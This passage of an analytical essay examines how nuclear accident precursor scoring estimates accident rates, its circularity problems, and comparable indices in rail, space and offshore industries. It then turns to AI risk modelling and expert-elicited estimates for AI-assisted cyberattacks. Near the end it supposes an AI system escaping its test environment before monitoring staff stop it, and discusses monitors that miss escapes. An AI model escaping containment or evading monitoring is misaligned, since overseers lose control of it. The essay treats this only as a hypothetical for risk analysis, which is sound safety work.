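Wheatley and colleagues identify the same problem in how Three Mile Island is scored. The relief valve could have closed properly, so the same circumstances would not always end in core damage. Scoring the accident as 1 while also scoring the events that led partway to it overcounts the risk.

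Overcounting does not explain the whole gap between the 1982 report and WASH-1400, though. If the original range was three times too high, the corrected range would be about 6 to 15 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, which is still more than ten times the WASH-1400 estimate.

### Counting each path once

Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens, who examined in 1990 how the method could serve European chemical plants, studied alternatives to the plain sum. Vicki Bier and Woojune Yi also studied such alternatives in 1995. In 1996 Johnson and Rasmuson developed a Bayesian approach for the NRC's program. The choice between such estimators depends on how much one trusts the model and how many events there are.

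One option is to score every path at the same stage. In the example, an analyst could use only the events in which the first barrier failed, score each at 1 in 100, and ignore both the routine trips and whatever happened at the second barrier. This gives the correct result on average. But few events reach a late stage, and although many more reach an early one, their scores come almost entirely from the model.

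We could also estimate each barrier's failure rate from the record and multiply the results. Suppose the plants in the example run for 200 reactor-years and have 200 initiating events. The first barrier fails in 4 of the 200 events, and the second fails in none of those 4, so the estimated accident rate is zero. That is too low, because four trials are far too few to estimate the failure rate of a barrier that should fail 1 time in 100.

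A Bayesian estimate avoids the zero by starting with what engineers already believed. If their earlier knowledge about each barrier is worth one failure in 100 demands, adding the new record gives 5 failures in 300 demands for the first barrier, or 1.7%, and 1 in 104 for the second, or just under 1%. With one initiating event a year, the accident rate is about 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. Simply summing the same events, scored with the original failure rates, would give about 3.0. The Bayesian estimate counts each failure only once, and is higher than the original 1.0 because the first barrier failed twice as often as expected.

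The weak point is the assumption that the barriers fail independently. At Browns Ferry, one fire disabled all the emergency cooling at the first reactor. Multiplying the ordinary failure rates of the separate systems would have made that outcome look almost impossible. Bier and Yi also published a Bayesian method for dependencies in precursor data, but any such method needs enough joint failures to estimate how strong the dependence is.

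### The rate after Three Mile Island

For 1980 and 1981, Sattison reports 58 precursors and a rate of 1.6 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, about a fourteenth of his figure for the previous period. He attributes the fall to more reliable systems, additional protection and fewer failures that affected several systems at once.

Luck could account for a good part of the fall. The scores of the six events on the NRC's list from those two years add up to only 0.021, and the highest is 0.007. At a rate of 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, that total implies about 130 reactor-years. If events as serious as Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco had continued at the old rate of three in 445 reactor-years, there would still have been about a 40% chance of none in 130. Without those three events, the earlier rate is about 7 per 10,000 reactor-years and the fall is roughly fourfold. In Oak Ridge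 National Laboratory's report on the two years, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, the analysts could not show that every decrease was statistically significant, but they thought that the decreases and other factors together indicated a lower risk.

The reports on 1984 to 1986 listed how many precursors fell into each band of scores instead of giving an average rate, because the program's emphasis had moved from the industry average to specific events. Sattison also warns against inferring a trend in overall risk from the series, since the selection rules and models changed so often. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the simpler calculations in use until 1992 may have overstated some scores. But the early screening usually dropped failures that left a backup working, so the counts for the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low.

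The number of event reports also fell. Lochbaum counts 3,861 in 1981 and 372 in 2001, and attributes most of the drop to narrower reporting rules. A fall in precursors per report, or in reports per plant, is therefore weak evidence that safety improved unless the rules stayed the same.

The NRC now publishes an ASP index, which shows the total risk from precursors each year for the average plant. The index spreads the risk from a long-lasting fault over the whole time it lasted. From 2015 to 2024 the index had no statistically significant trend. According to the NRC, 2 of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the decade's total risk.

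We can estimate a rough accident rate from that percentage. One of the two events, the Duane Arnold windstorm, scored 8 in 10,000. The other was an important precursor but not a significant one, so it scored between 1 and 10 in 10,000. The total for all 74 must therefore be between about 14 and 28 in 10,000. Dividing that by about 950 reactor-years gives about 0.015 to 0.03 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, far below even the WASH-1400 estimate.

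The plain sum is an unreliable estimate of the true rate. It is too high on average, but in most decades it will be too low, because most decades do not contain one of the rare events that account for much of the risk. A single event like the Browns Ferry fire would have multiplied the decade's total by 150 to 300.

### Rates from actual core-damage accidents

Three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan suffered core damage after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, Wheatley and colleagues count five core-damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. The rate is 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 10. Counting Fukushima as one accident lowers the rate to 2 per 10,000.

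Either figure is hard to reconcile with a worldwide average of 0.1 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, the international limit for new plants. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 1 in 2,000. But the worldwide average covers very different reactors and decades, so it may not describe any plant running today.

Precursors allow a finer comparison, and Wheatley and colleagues used the sum to make one. They separated the largest accidents from the other events.

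| Region | Reactor-years | Rate per 10,000 without the largest accidents | Addition from the largest accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all years | 4,300 | 2.5 | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) |
| United States, from 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 | None |
| Northern and Western Europe and Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 | None |
| Japan, Korea and India | 2,800 | 1.4 | 12.1 (Fukushima Daiichi and its neighbor Daini) |
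| Eastern Europe, including the former Soviet Union | 2,300 | 4.8 | 4.3 (Chernobyl) |

The scores for events outside the United States are very imprecise because the team converted them from ratings on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which sorts events by severity into a few broad levels. In the row for Japan, Korea and India, one natural disaster outweighs everything else in the region's history.

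To compare events more consistently, Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, built two standard risk models, one for each main type of water-cooled reactor. An analyst can switch safety systems on or off to match a plant, then score its events on the same basis as those at other plants. The results agreed well with published results from detailed PRAs, and researchers can use the models without access to an operator's own.

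The standard models use equipment failure rates from American data, so an accident rate based on them won't reflect the added risk in a country with less reliable pumps. The models also cover only accidents that start inside the plant's own systems or with a loss of outside power. They exclude those started by fires, floods and earthquakes, although a fire caused the highest-scoring American precursor and an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima accident.

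The choice of accident rate greatly affects the size of a charge. Wheatley and colleagues use a cautious rate of 1 accident per 10,000 reactor-years for Western plants and an average cost of $100 billion per accident, which gives an expected cost of $10 million per reactor-year. At the same cost per accident, Sattison's rate for 1969–1979 would give $230 million per reactor-year, and his rate for 1980–1981 would give $16 million.

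### Whether the 1982 warning was right

Minarick and Kukielka did not intend the 1982 rate as a forecast for later decades. They expected the changes after Three Mile Island to reduce it considerably. As a forecast, it would have been far too high. The United States had no core-damage accident in the 3,440 reactor-years that Wheatley and colleagues count from 1980. At the 1982 rate of 23 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect about eight, and the chance of none would be less than 1 in 2,000.

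We can test the precursor estimate for 1970s plants against the Three Mile Island accident of March 28, 1979. The scores of the significant precursors before that date add up to about 0.95 expected accidents. Over some 400 reactor-years, that is a rate of one accident every 420 reactor-years, and the first accident came after about 400. At the WASH-1400 rate, the chance of an accident in that time was about 2%.

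The match is less impressive than it looks. The analysts scored the events after Three Mile Island, when they already knew that a stuck valve and a misread instrument could lead to a serious accident. Without Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, the sum for the period before the accident falls to about 6 per 10,000. If that sum also counts each path three times, the corrected rate is about 2 per 10,000, which is within the WASH-1400 range.

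Minarick and Kukielka were probably right that the central WASH-1400 estimate was too low for the plants of their period, but it could have been too low by a factor of 4 or a factor of 40. The clean record since 1980 does not show how large the error was, because a rate of 3 per 10,000, the PRA average in 1983, would still have given about a one in three chance of no accident.

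## What scored events can and cannot test in the model

Checking a forecast against precursor scores is circular for the last barriers on an accident path, because the scores come from the same kind of model as the forecast and operating events rarely test those barriers. Circularity is much less of a problem for the number and kind of events, which depend on what happened at the plants.

### The circularity objection

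The objection rests on three premises:

1. An event's score is the probability that the remaining barriers would have failed too.
2. Those barriers did not fail, so the analyst takes the probability from the model.
3. If the model overrates the barriers, the scores and the forecast are both too low, by about the same factor.

If all three are true, the scores can agree with the forecast when both are wrong.

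Suppose the steam-driven pump at the invented plant really fails 1 time in 2 instead of 1 in 10. The true accident rate is then 5 in 10,000 a year, not 1 in 10,000. Over ten years, the 100 plants will have, on average, one event in which both the outside power and the generators fail. The analyst scores it at 1 in 10, the assumed failure rate of the pump, and divides by 1,000 plant-years. The result is 1 in 10,000, the same as the forecast. Each operator would keep paying $1 million a year instead of $5 million, and the precursor record would seem to support the lower charge.

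A second, independent model would help, and the NRC scores events with its own plant models. But *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005) reports that core damage frequencies from those models differed from the operators' own by no more than 15 to 20%. NRC staff had compared the two sets of models in detail and corrected the problems they found, so any remaining mistake was probably in both. Reyes also reported that the precursor index for 1993–2004 matched the NRC models' core damage frequencies to within an order of magnitude, but this is weak evidence because the same models supplied the scores.

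Scores can also change a great deal when the model changes. The score of 1 in 1,000 for the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 comes from recent models. Around 1982, analysts scored the same event at 7 in 100, according to the NRC's *Retrospective PRA*, a lecture from a 2019 training course.

### What the counts can reveal

The model does not determine how often outside power is lost or how many generators fail to start. The table shows what to expect at the 100 plants over ten years if one number in the model is five times too low.

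| Number that is too low | Power failures | Power and generators fail | Core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model is right) | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| How often outside power fails | 500 | 5 | 0.5 |
| How often the generators fail | 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| How often the pump fails | 100 | 1 | 0.5 |

In each of the last three rows, the accident rate is five times the forecast. An error in the rate of power failures would be obvious within a year, because about 50 would occur instead of 10. An error in the generators' failure rate would show up as five double failures, as in the earlier example. An error in the pump's failure rate would leave both precursor counts unchanged. The accident count would hardly help either, because even with 0.5 accidents expected, there is a 61% chance of none.

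### Which parts of the model the record tests

The record is most useful for testing how often common initiating events occur. Idaho National Laboratory collects the data for the NRC (St. Germain, 2014, *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data*). In the American data that Ayoub and colleagues use, a reactor loses outside power about 3 times in 100 years, with a standard deviation of only 14% of that rate. A large break in the cooling pipes is estimated to occur once in 170,000 reactor-years, with a standard deviation nearly twice the estimated rate. A fleet of 95 reactors should therefore lose outside power about three times a year but have a large pipe break only once in 1,800 years.

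Even common events can mislead if they share a cause. On August 14, 2003, a blackout in the northeastern United States cut outside power to nine plants, and eight of the nine losses counted as precursors. Reyes reports that precursors of this type became three times as frequent between 1993 and 2004, but found no significant trend when the blackout was excluded. Eight losses of power from one blackout are much weaker evidence about the usual rate than eight separate failures.

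The record can also test how often particular equipment fails, provided someone counts every failure and every demand on the equipment. The precursor list is not enough, because it usually omits generator faults that last less than a month. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 16 precursors with failed emergency generators in three years, matching the program's previous high in 1990–1992. This count is a good reason to recheck the generators' failure rate, although the ten-year trend was not statistically significant.

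Equipment needed only late on the path to an accident is rarely used in real events. Of the 33 precursors between 1993 and 2004 that began with a loss of outside power, five occurred while part of the plant's emergency power was unavailable. The steam-driven feedwater pumps were available in every such event that the staff analyzed at pressurized-water reactors. But even 33 successes in a row would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 9%. Routine tests provide many more trials, but they do not reproduce accident conditions.

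Failures with a shared cause are harder to test. Suppose each of two generators fails 1 time in 100. If the failures were independent, both would fail together 1 time in 10,000. Ayoub and colleagues assume that between 2% and 20% of failures also disable the duplicate equipment, which raises the figure to between 3 and 21 in 10,000. In a thousand demands, a given generator would fail about ten times, and between 0.2 and 2 of those failures would be shared, which is too few to estimate the true percentage well. For causes that affect several different systems, such as bad procedures, the assumed range is 0.02% to 2%, a factor of 100.

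A shared flaw can also stay hidden for decades. In November 2001, the operator of the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin reported that a loss of compressed air could close valves and disable all the emergency feedwater pumps. The flaw had existed since the plant was built about 30 years earlier. It scored 6 in 10,000 at one reactor and 7 in 10,000 at the other. Half of the faults that became precursors between 1997 and 2004 had begun before that period, so a low precursor count in one year may only mean that nobody has found the faults yet.

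The record is even less useful for estimating human recovery, because crews face a different problem in every emergency. At the Catawba plant in 1996, operators took 2 hours and 25 minutes to restore emergency power to a set of safety equipment. That one success doesn't show how often other crews would succeed. Ayoub and colleagues put the chance that a crew fails to restore an emergency generator at anywhere from 8% to 80%.

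An event's score also depends on what analysts know about the crew. After a fire at the Robinson plant in 2010, the NRC gave the event a quick score of 4 in 100,000, but the later precursor analysis gave 4 in 10,000. For the later analysis, analysts assumed that the crew could not restore the main feedwater, and they accounted for cooling water that had been flowing away from the reactor coolant pumps' seals without the operators knowing.

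### Paths missing from the model

Events can reveal accident paths missing from the model. Siu, Gifford and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Qualitative PRA Insights from Operational Events* that such evidence helps "stimulate and temper imagination" in the search for accident scenarios. At the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in 1996, for example, ice on the water intake screens disabled half of the emergency service water while the steam-driven feedwater pump was also unavailable.

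Reyes lists the Wolf Creek ice among the precursors with causes or failures that the plant's own model did not explicitly include. These made up about 26% of all precursors from 1993 to 2004 but a much larger share of the total precursor risk. Faults at four reactors, two at Point Beach and two at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, contributed 47% of that risk, and three significant precursors contributed another 27%. The four faults and two of the three significant precursors are on Reyes's list, and together they account for about 69% of the total risk.

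This is the best evidence against the circularity objection. To score such an event, an analyst has to add whatever the model lacks, so the score contains information that the forecast did not. Still, a model can cover an unlisted cause within a pump's general failure rate, and Reyes did not conclude that every gap needed its own path. Hunter reports no new types of component failure for 2015–2024. Reactor models have been corrected this way for decades, but a model of AI catastrophe would start without such corrections.

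### Expected and observed counts

A stricter test compares the whole pattern of scores with the pattern the model predicts. The model lists combinations of failures, so an analyst can calculate how often each should occur and what it would score. The analyst then adds up the frequencies within a score band and multiplies by the number of reactor-years to get the expected number of events. If the model implies four events with scores between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, ten or more would occur by chance only about 0.8% of the time.

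The same version of the model has to supply both the expected counts and the scores. If it overestimates how well the last barrier works, it will put some events in too low a band, but its expected counts will also include them in that band. Comparing the expected and scored counts therefore tests how often events occur, but not how well the last barrier works.

A rough version of the test needs only the model's core damage frequency. If one kind of event occurs f times per reactor-year and scores s, it leads to f × s accidents per reactor-year. That cannot exceed the core damage frequency (CDF), so

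f ≤ CDF / s

WASH-1400 estimated 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or about 0.022 in the 445 reactor-years up to the end of 1979. If that estimate is right, we should expect at most 0.22 events that score 1 in 10 or higher. Different events can belong to the same accident path, so we should raise this limit, perhaps threefold, to 0.67. The record contains three such events: Browns Ferry, Rancho Seco and Three Mile Island. With 0.67 expected, the chance of three or more is about 3%. This is evidence against the WASH-1400 estimate, but it isn't decisive, because the scores came from later models and a path with more barriers would allow more overlap.

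Sattison gives the actual counts of precursors by probability band for 1984 to 1997, but not the expected counts. In the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, there were 13 precursors in 1991, then 7, 4 and 1 in the next three years. Changes in scoring may explain part of the fall, because in 1992 analysts began crediting plants for additional equipment and procedures, and in 1994 they switched to more detailed models.

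Changes in what the program covers cause similar problems. Reyes found 23 precursors from 2000 onward that the earlier selection rules would have excluded. He also warned that scores within a factor of about 3 are hard to tell apart, which means many events could fall into either of two neighboring bands.

### Events that nobody scored

Some events never receive a score. Starting with the 1988 report, the program's analysts listed potentially significant events that they found impractical to analyze or, in some years, lacked the information to analyze.

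| Year | Precursors | Potentially significant events without a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 32 | 28 |
| 1989 | 30 | 27 |
| 1990 | 28 | 53 |
| 1991 | 29 | 45 |
| 1992 | 27 | 51 |
| 1993 | 16 | 19 |
| 1994 | 9 | 12 |
| 1995 | 10 | 1 |
| 1996 | 14 | 2 |
| 1997 | 5 | 0 |

From 1988 to 1992, analysts identified 146 precursors and left 204 other events unscored. Adding up the scores counts those 204 events as zero risk. If each of the 53 unscored events from 1990 had scored 1 in 10,000, they would have added 0.0053 to that year's total. The 28 precursors from that year add up to between 0.0007 and 0.007, so the omitted risk could have been as large as the published risk.

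Some of these events only lacked information, rather than falling outside the model. But Sattison argues that if analysts cannot place a noteworthy event on any path, the model may be inadequate. The models introduced in 1994 covered more initiating events, such as a burst steam generator tube, which may be one reason the unscored events almost disappeared. The number of precursors also fell, so fewer events of any kind may have reached the analysts. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an analyst today can still dismiss an event without calculating its risk if the calculation is not readily feasible and other evidence suggests the risk was small.

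### Davis-Besse in 2002

In February 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that coolant leaking from cracks in the nozzles through which the control rods pass had corroded the head of the reactor vessel, the steel lid over the core. If the head had broken open, the plant would have needed both its high-pressure injection pumps and the sump that collects leaked water for reuse. Because of two other faults, the pumps might have stopped working and debris could have clogged the sump.

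The plant's own model did not explicitly include this combination. The NRC's score of 6 in 1,000 is the highest since 1991, but the final analysis came out in March 2005, three years after the discovery.

Leaks from cracked nozzles at nine other reactors between December 2000 and November 2001 had already given a warning. The NRC issued a bulletin and an information notice about the cracking in fiscal year 2001. But in September 2005 its staff still had not finished scoring those leaks, because they first had to work out how often cracked nozzles fail over time. Anyone who relied on a sum of scores in early 2002 would therefore have given the cracks no weight.

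Davis-Besse also had five earlier events on Reyes's list of significant precursors, more than any other reactor. A model that uses average failure rates will miss whatever makes one plant worse than the rest. Ayoub and colleagues say that most models leave out causes that can affect a whole plant, such as poor safety culture and organization.

### Fukushima and natural hazards

At Fukushima Daiichi, the 2011 earthquake cut off outside power, and less than an hour later the tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators. Equipment failures usually produce many partial events for every accident, but a disaster that disables several safety barriers together may produce none.

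Suppose the invented plant also faces a flood that comes once in 1,000 years and disables the outside power, the generators and the pump. The flood raises the accident rate from 1 to about 11 in 10,000 a year. Over 1,000 plant-years we would expect one such flood, and it would cause core damage. Before it came, the counts of power losses and generator failures would match the original forecast.

Smaller floods could provide a warning only if analysts ask what a larger flood would have done. The NRC's lecture lists "neglect of hazard variations" among the problems in using scores to estimate accident rates. If a wave stops half a meter below the generators, nothing has failed, and analysts score the event using the wave's actual height. Historical records of waves and earthquakes would be a better check on this part of a forecast than events at reactors. The nearby Fukushima Daini plant had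 a near miss, but the same tsunami caused it, so it came too late to warn anyone.

*Learning from Trending, Precursor Analysis, and System Failures*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, describes two kinds of signal that people sometimes recognize only after a major accident. One points to an unknown cause, and the other suggests that a known cause is more likely than anyone thought. Fukushima fits the second kind more closely, because engineers knew a tsunami could reach the site but underestimated how high it might be.

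American precursor scores left out much of this risk until recently. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models in December 2017 and added high winds in 2020. Before these additions, the score for a broken generator usually ignored the chance of an earthquake while the generator was out of service. Most of the models still don't include fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts estimate those risks from other documents, some of which date from the mid-1990s. According to Hunter, natural events caused five of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, most often hurricanes and high winds. These events provide little evidence about how a plant would withstand a severe earthquake.

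### Changes that events have made to models

One of the program's stated aims is to improve the NRC's models, including how they treat shared failures, recovery by operators, support systems and alternative ways to cool the core. The first models covered only four initiating events, and analysts drew new event trees for events that did not fit, according to Sattison. For the 1987 precursors, analysts also revised the models to reflect new data on operators' performance. By 2005, staff had used recent operating data to update the failure rates and initiating-event rates in all 72 of the agency's plant models.

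Ayoub and colleagues used events more extensively to build their two standard models. After studying hundreds of precursors, they included harmful actions by operators, mistakes during maintenance and causes that affect several systems at once. They estimated the probabilities of some of these problems from expert opinion and how often each one appeared in their database.

Adding a new accident path to the model raises the estimated accident rate, while giving credit for backup equipment lowers it. Such changes also make it harder to compare expected and observed counts over time. A regulator can avoid this by keeping the old version of the model and scoring new events with both versions.

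## The risk model that an event is scored against

The NRC scores events with a detailed model of each plant. Safety programs for spacecraft, railways and offshore oil use much less detail, but their results mainly show which problems are urgent and whether risk is rising. To test a forecast of how often catastrophes happen, or a charge based on that forecast, analysts need a probability for each step on the path to one.

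Researchers have started to publish models of this kind for AI. The most detailed cover cyberattacks by people who use AI. Simulated experts supplied most of the numbers for the effect of AI, and there are few real events to test those numbers against.

### Scoring events without a full accident model

NASA's *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* (2011) describes how the agency evaluates anomalies, cases where equipment behaves in a way engineers did not expect. Analysts judge each anomaly partly by calculation and partly by structured discussion. They also consider what it could do in other circumstances, much as the Babcock & Wilcox engineer considered what the Davis-Besse valve event could have done at full power. To support these judgments, NASA provides a grading tool and a numerical index, the Anomalous Condition Risk Index.

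In *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems*, Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues call the process a bridge between risk models and anomalies. The models often rely on historical or generic failure statistics, while an anomaly shows how a particular system is failing. The process picks out the anomalies that could lead to something worse unless engineers fix the cause. Ranking the anomalies is enough for that purpose, but a ranking doesn't show whether a mission fails 1 time in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

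British railways score events with a formula called the Precursor Indicator Model (PIM). Collier's *Regional risk monitoring with the Precursor Indicator Model* explains that train accidents are too rare to reveal the risk by themselves. The rail industry's safety body, RSSB, therefore tracks their possible causes. RSSB's *Safety Risk Analysis* describes the model's inputs as the past year's near misses, faults, failures and errors that could have led to an accident in other circumstances. The model covers 60 types of precursor, 44 of which RSSB updates from the industry's reporting system, according to RSSB's *Network Rail and risk groups use PIM to track train accident risk*. The model's output is a risk per million train miles.

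The weights come from a larger model. RSSB's *An Overview of The Precursor Indicator Model* says that the indicator is calibrated against the Safety Risk Model, which estimates all the significant risks on the main line. To see how such a calibration could work, suppose the larger model attributes 0.6 deaths a year to trains that pass a red signal, and 300 trains do so in a typical year. Each case then counts as 0.002 deaths. If 360 trains pass a red signal the following year, the indicator rises from 0.6 to 0.72. (These numbers are invented.)

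Norway's offshore safety regulator has run a similar project, RNNP, since about 2000. The regulator counts events such as gas leaks, loss of well control and ships on a collision course with a platform, and weights each type by the number of deaths it could be expected to cause. It then adjusts the total for the amount of activity and compares it with earlier years.

| Program | What analysts score | Source of the weights | What they compare the result with |
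|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | Events and faults at each plant | A PRA of the plant | A fixed threshold and the accident rates from risk models |
| NASA | Anomalies in space systems | Calculation and structured discussion | Other anomalies, to decide which need fixing |
| British railways | Faults, errors and near misses of 60 types | The Safety Risk Model | Earlier periods, per million train miles |
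| Norwegian offshore industry | Leaks, well incidents, ships on collision course and similar events | Expected loss of life for each type of event | Earlier years, adjusted for activity |

An index like the British or Norwegian one can show a trend even if its weights are wrong. In simplified form, it is

index = (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / T

where n₁ is the number of events of one type, w₁ is their weight and T is the exposure. If every weight is ten times too low, the index is ten times too low in both years, and the percentage change between them is still correct. Unequal errors don't cancel in this way. If only the weight for red signals is too low, a surge in trains that pass them will hardly move the index.

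A regulator could use such an index to adjust a charge, but not to set the initial amount. If the index rises by half, a charge of $1 million becomes $1.5 million. If the right charge was $10 million to begin with, it is now $15 million, and the operator's underpayment has grown from $9 million to $13.5 million. An AI index with rough weights would have the same limitation, although it would be much easier to build than a full risk model.

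### Why capability thresholds and safety arguments give no score

Developers of the most advanced AI systems mostly manage risk with capability thresholds. A company tests whether its system can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack, and adds safeguards if it can. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that these tests show whether a capability exists, but not how likely or severe the harm would be.

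Suppose an AI system breaks out of its test environment and the company's monitoring staff stop it. The company had already judged the system to be above its threshold for cyber capabilities, and the escape doesn't change that judgment, whether the staff were the last safeguard or three more remained. An event score has to distinguish between these two cases, because the chance of catastrophe could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

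Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case might claim that the test environment is secure, that staff would notice an escape, and that they could shut the system down in time. The escape disproves the first claim, but if the other two have no probabilities, nobody can calculate whether the remaining chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

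Several researchers have proposed adding probabilities to safety cases. This would help, but confidence in a claim is different from a failure rate. An expert might be 90% sure that the monitoring never misses an escape and think there is a 10% chance that it misses every one. If it then misses one, the expert should expect it to miss the next ten as well. If the monitoring instead had an ordinary failure rate of 1 in 10, the expert should expect it to miss only one of those ten.

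Safety cases and risk models can support each other. Jackson and colleagues suggest using a risk model's estimates as evidence in a safety case. An analyst could then score an event with the model and check whether the safety case's argument still holds.

Numbers also make a forecast easier to prove wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compares a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage with a prediction that it will increase damage tenfold. If consistent records show no visible increase, that is evidence against the tenfold prediction, but "significantly" is vague enough to fit almost any result.

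### How AI risk models get their numbers

AI risk modeling, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines it, combines detailed scenarios with estimates of risk. The method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues propose has six steps. Their main example is cyberattacks, where the expected damage per year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

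The modelers first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep only a few that are plausible and representative. Next, they divide each attack into steps that an expert can estimate. They then estimate every number for a world without AI assistance, using historical records and expert review.

The fourth step is to choose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that measures what an AI system can do. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Finally, a computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage for each draw, which gives a range of results.

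Suppose, using invented figures, that ten criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 30 per group and the success rate to 10%, the expected damage rises to $30 million. The method separates these factors because AI can affect them differently. An AI that only makes attacks faster changes the number of attempts, while one that makes attackers more skilled changes the success rate.

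The modelers get estimates through an established procedure called the IDEA protocol. Each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and privately revise their numbers. The group does not have to agree, because the modelers combine the final estimates mathematically.

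To test whether reviewers would catch mistakes, the modelers falsified 3 of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending all 12 to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is a useful check against careless review, but it involved one person and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues considered using incident reports as an input, but decided that AI-specific reports were too scarce for robust analysis and might not reflect how newer systems behave. They expect to include such reports as more data becomes available. For now, the model's estimates of what AI adds come from benchmarks and expert judgment, so real events would be independent evidence if someone collected them.

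### Seven experts and one step of an attack

An early test of the method covered a single step. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large company, installs malware and steals data or demands a ransom. Experts estimated only the chance that the group succeeds in creating and deploying the malware, given that the phishing had worked. Professional forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% without AI.

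The team invited 20 experts, and seven completed the two-hour workshop. It later excluded two participants who had misunderstood the question. The experts considered five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, and for each task assumed that it was the hardest one the AI could reliably solve. They worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per task, including five for discussion.

| Time the fastest human team needed for the task | Final estimates in group A | Final estimates in group B |
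|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

Overall, the experts thought that the AI systems of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that an AI able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

The groups disagreed about what the puzzles measure. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles do not capture. Testing with more puzzles would not settle the disagreement, and the team recommended tests closer to real attacks, such as comparing how well people do with and without an AI's help.

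The disagreement on a single step is modest. The highest and lowest estimates for the 244-minute task differ by a factor of 1.8, compared with a factor of ten for a reactor crew's chance of failing to restore a generator. But if two experts disagreed by a factor of 1.8 in the same direction on three steps, their results would differ by a factor of about 6. The pilot's estimates may also be closer together than the experts' independent opinions, since one expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

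### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the full method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two of them involve sabotage of critical infrastructure. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because one scenario alone required about 50 sets of estimates from each person.

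For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts. It gave an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five different professional backgrounds and collected an estimate from each. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, where simulated and human experts could be compared directly, their probabilities differed by at most 6% on average and never by more than 15%. They agreed much less on quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts' final estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. A charge proportional to that risk could therefore also differ more than tenfold, depending on who supplied the estimates.

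The human experts varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38 across the nine experts and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attacks was only a third of the figure for attacks without AI, possibly because the expert had overlooked that figure.

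In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The team presented the numbers as illustrative and advised against using the exact values for decisions. That advice rules out setting a charge directly from the numbers, but they can still be tested against later events.

To score an attack that defenders stopped partway, an analyst would multiply the chances of success for the remaining steps. This works only if the attack followed the order in which the experts estimated the steps. The team notes that the models can't give the chance of success at one step given success at an arbitrary other step. Each step also covers every use of a tactic. An intruder who has moved from one computer to another may have to do so again, so the analyst can't treat that step as complete. Scoring most real attacks would therefore require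 extra estimates.

### Ranges that span a factor of ten

Precise probabilities may imply more knowledge than anyone has. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to choose from broad bands of likelihood and severity, typically an order of magnitude wide. Assessors start from an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate.

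Wisakanto and colleagues explain why the reactor method does not transfer directly to AI. An engineer can divide a power network into generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but a modern AI system has no comparable parts. It may also develop new ways to fail, which they compare to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

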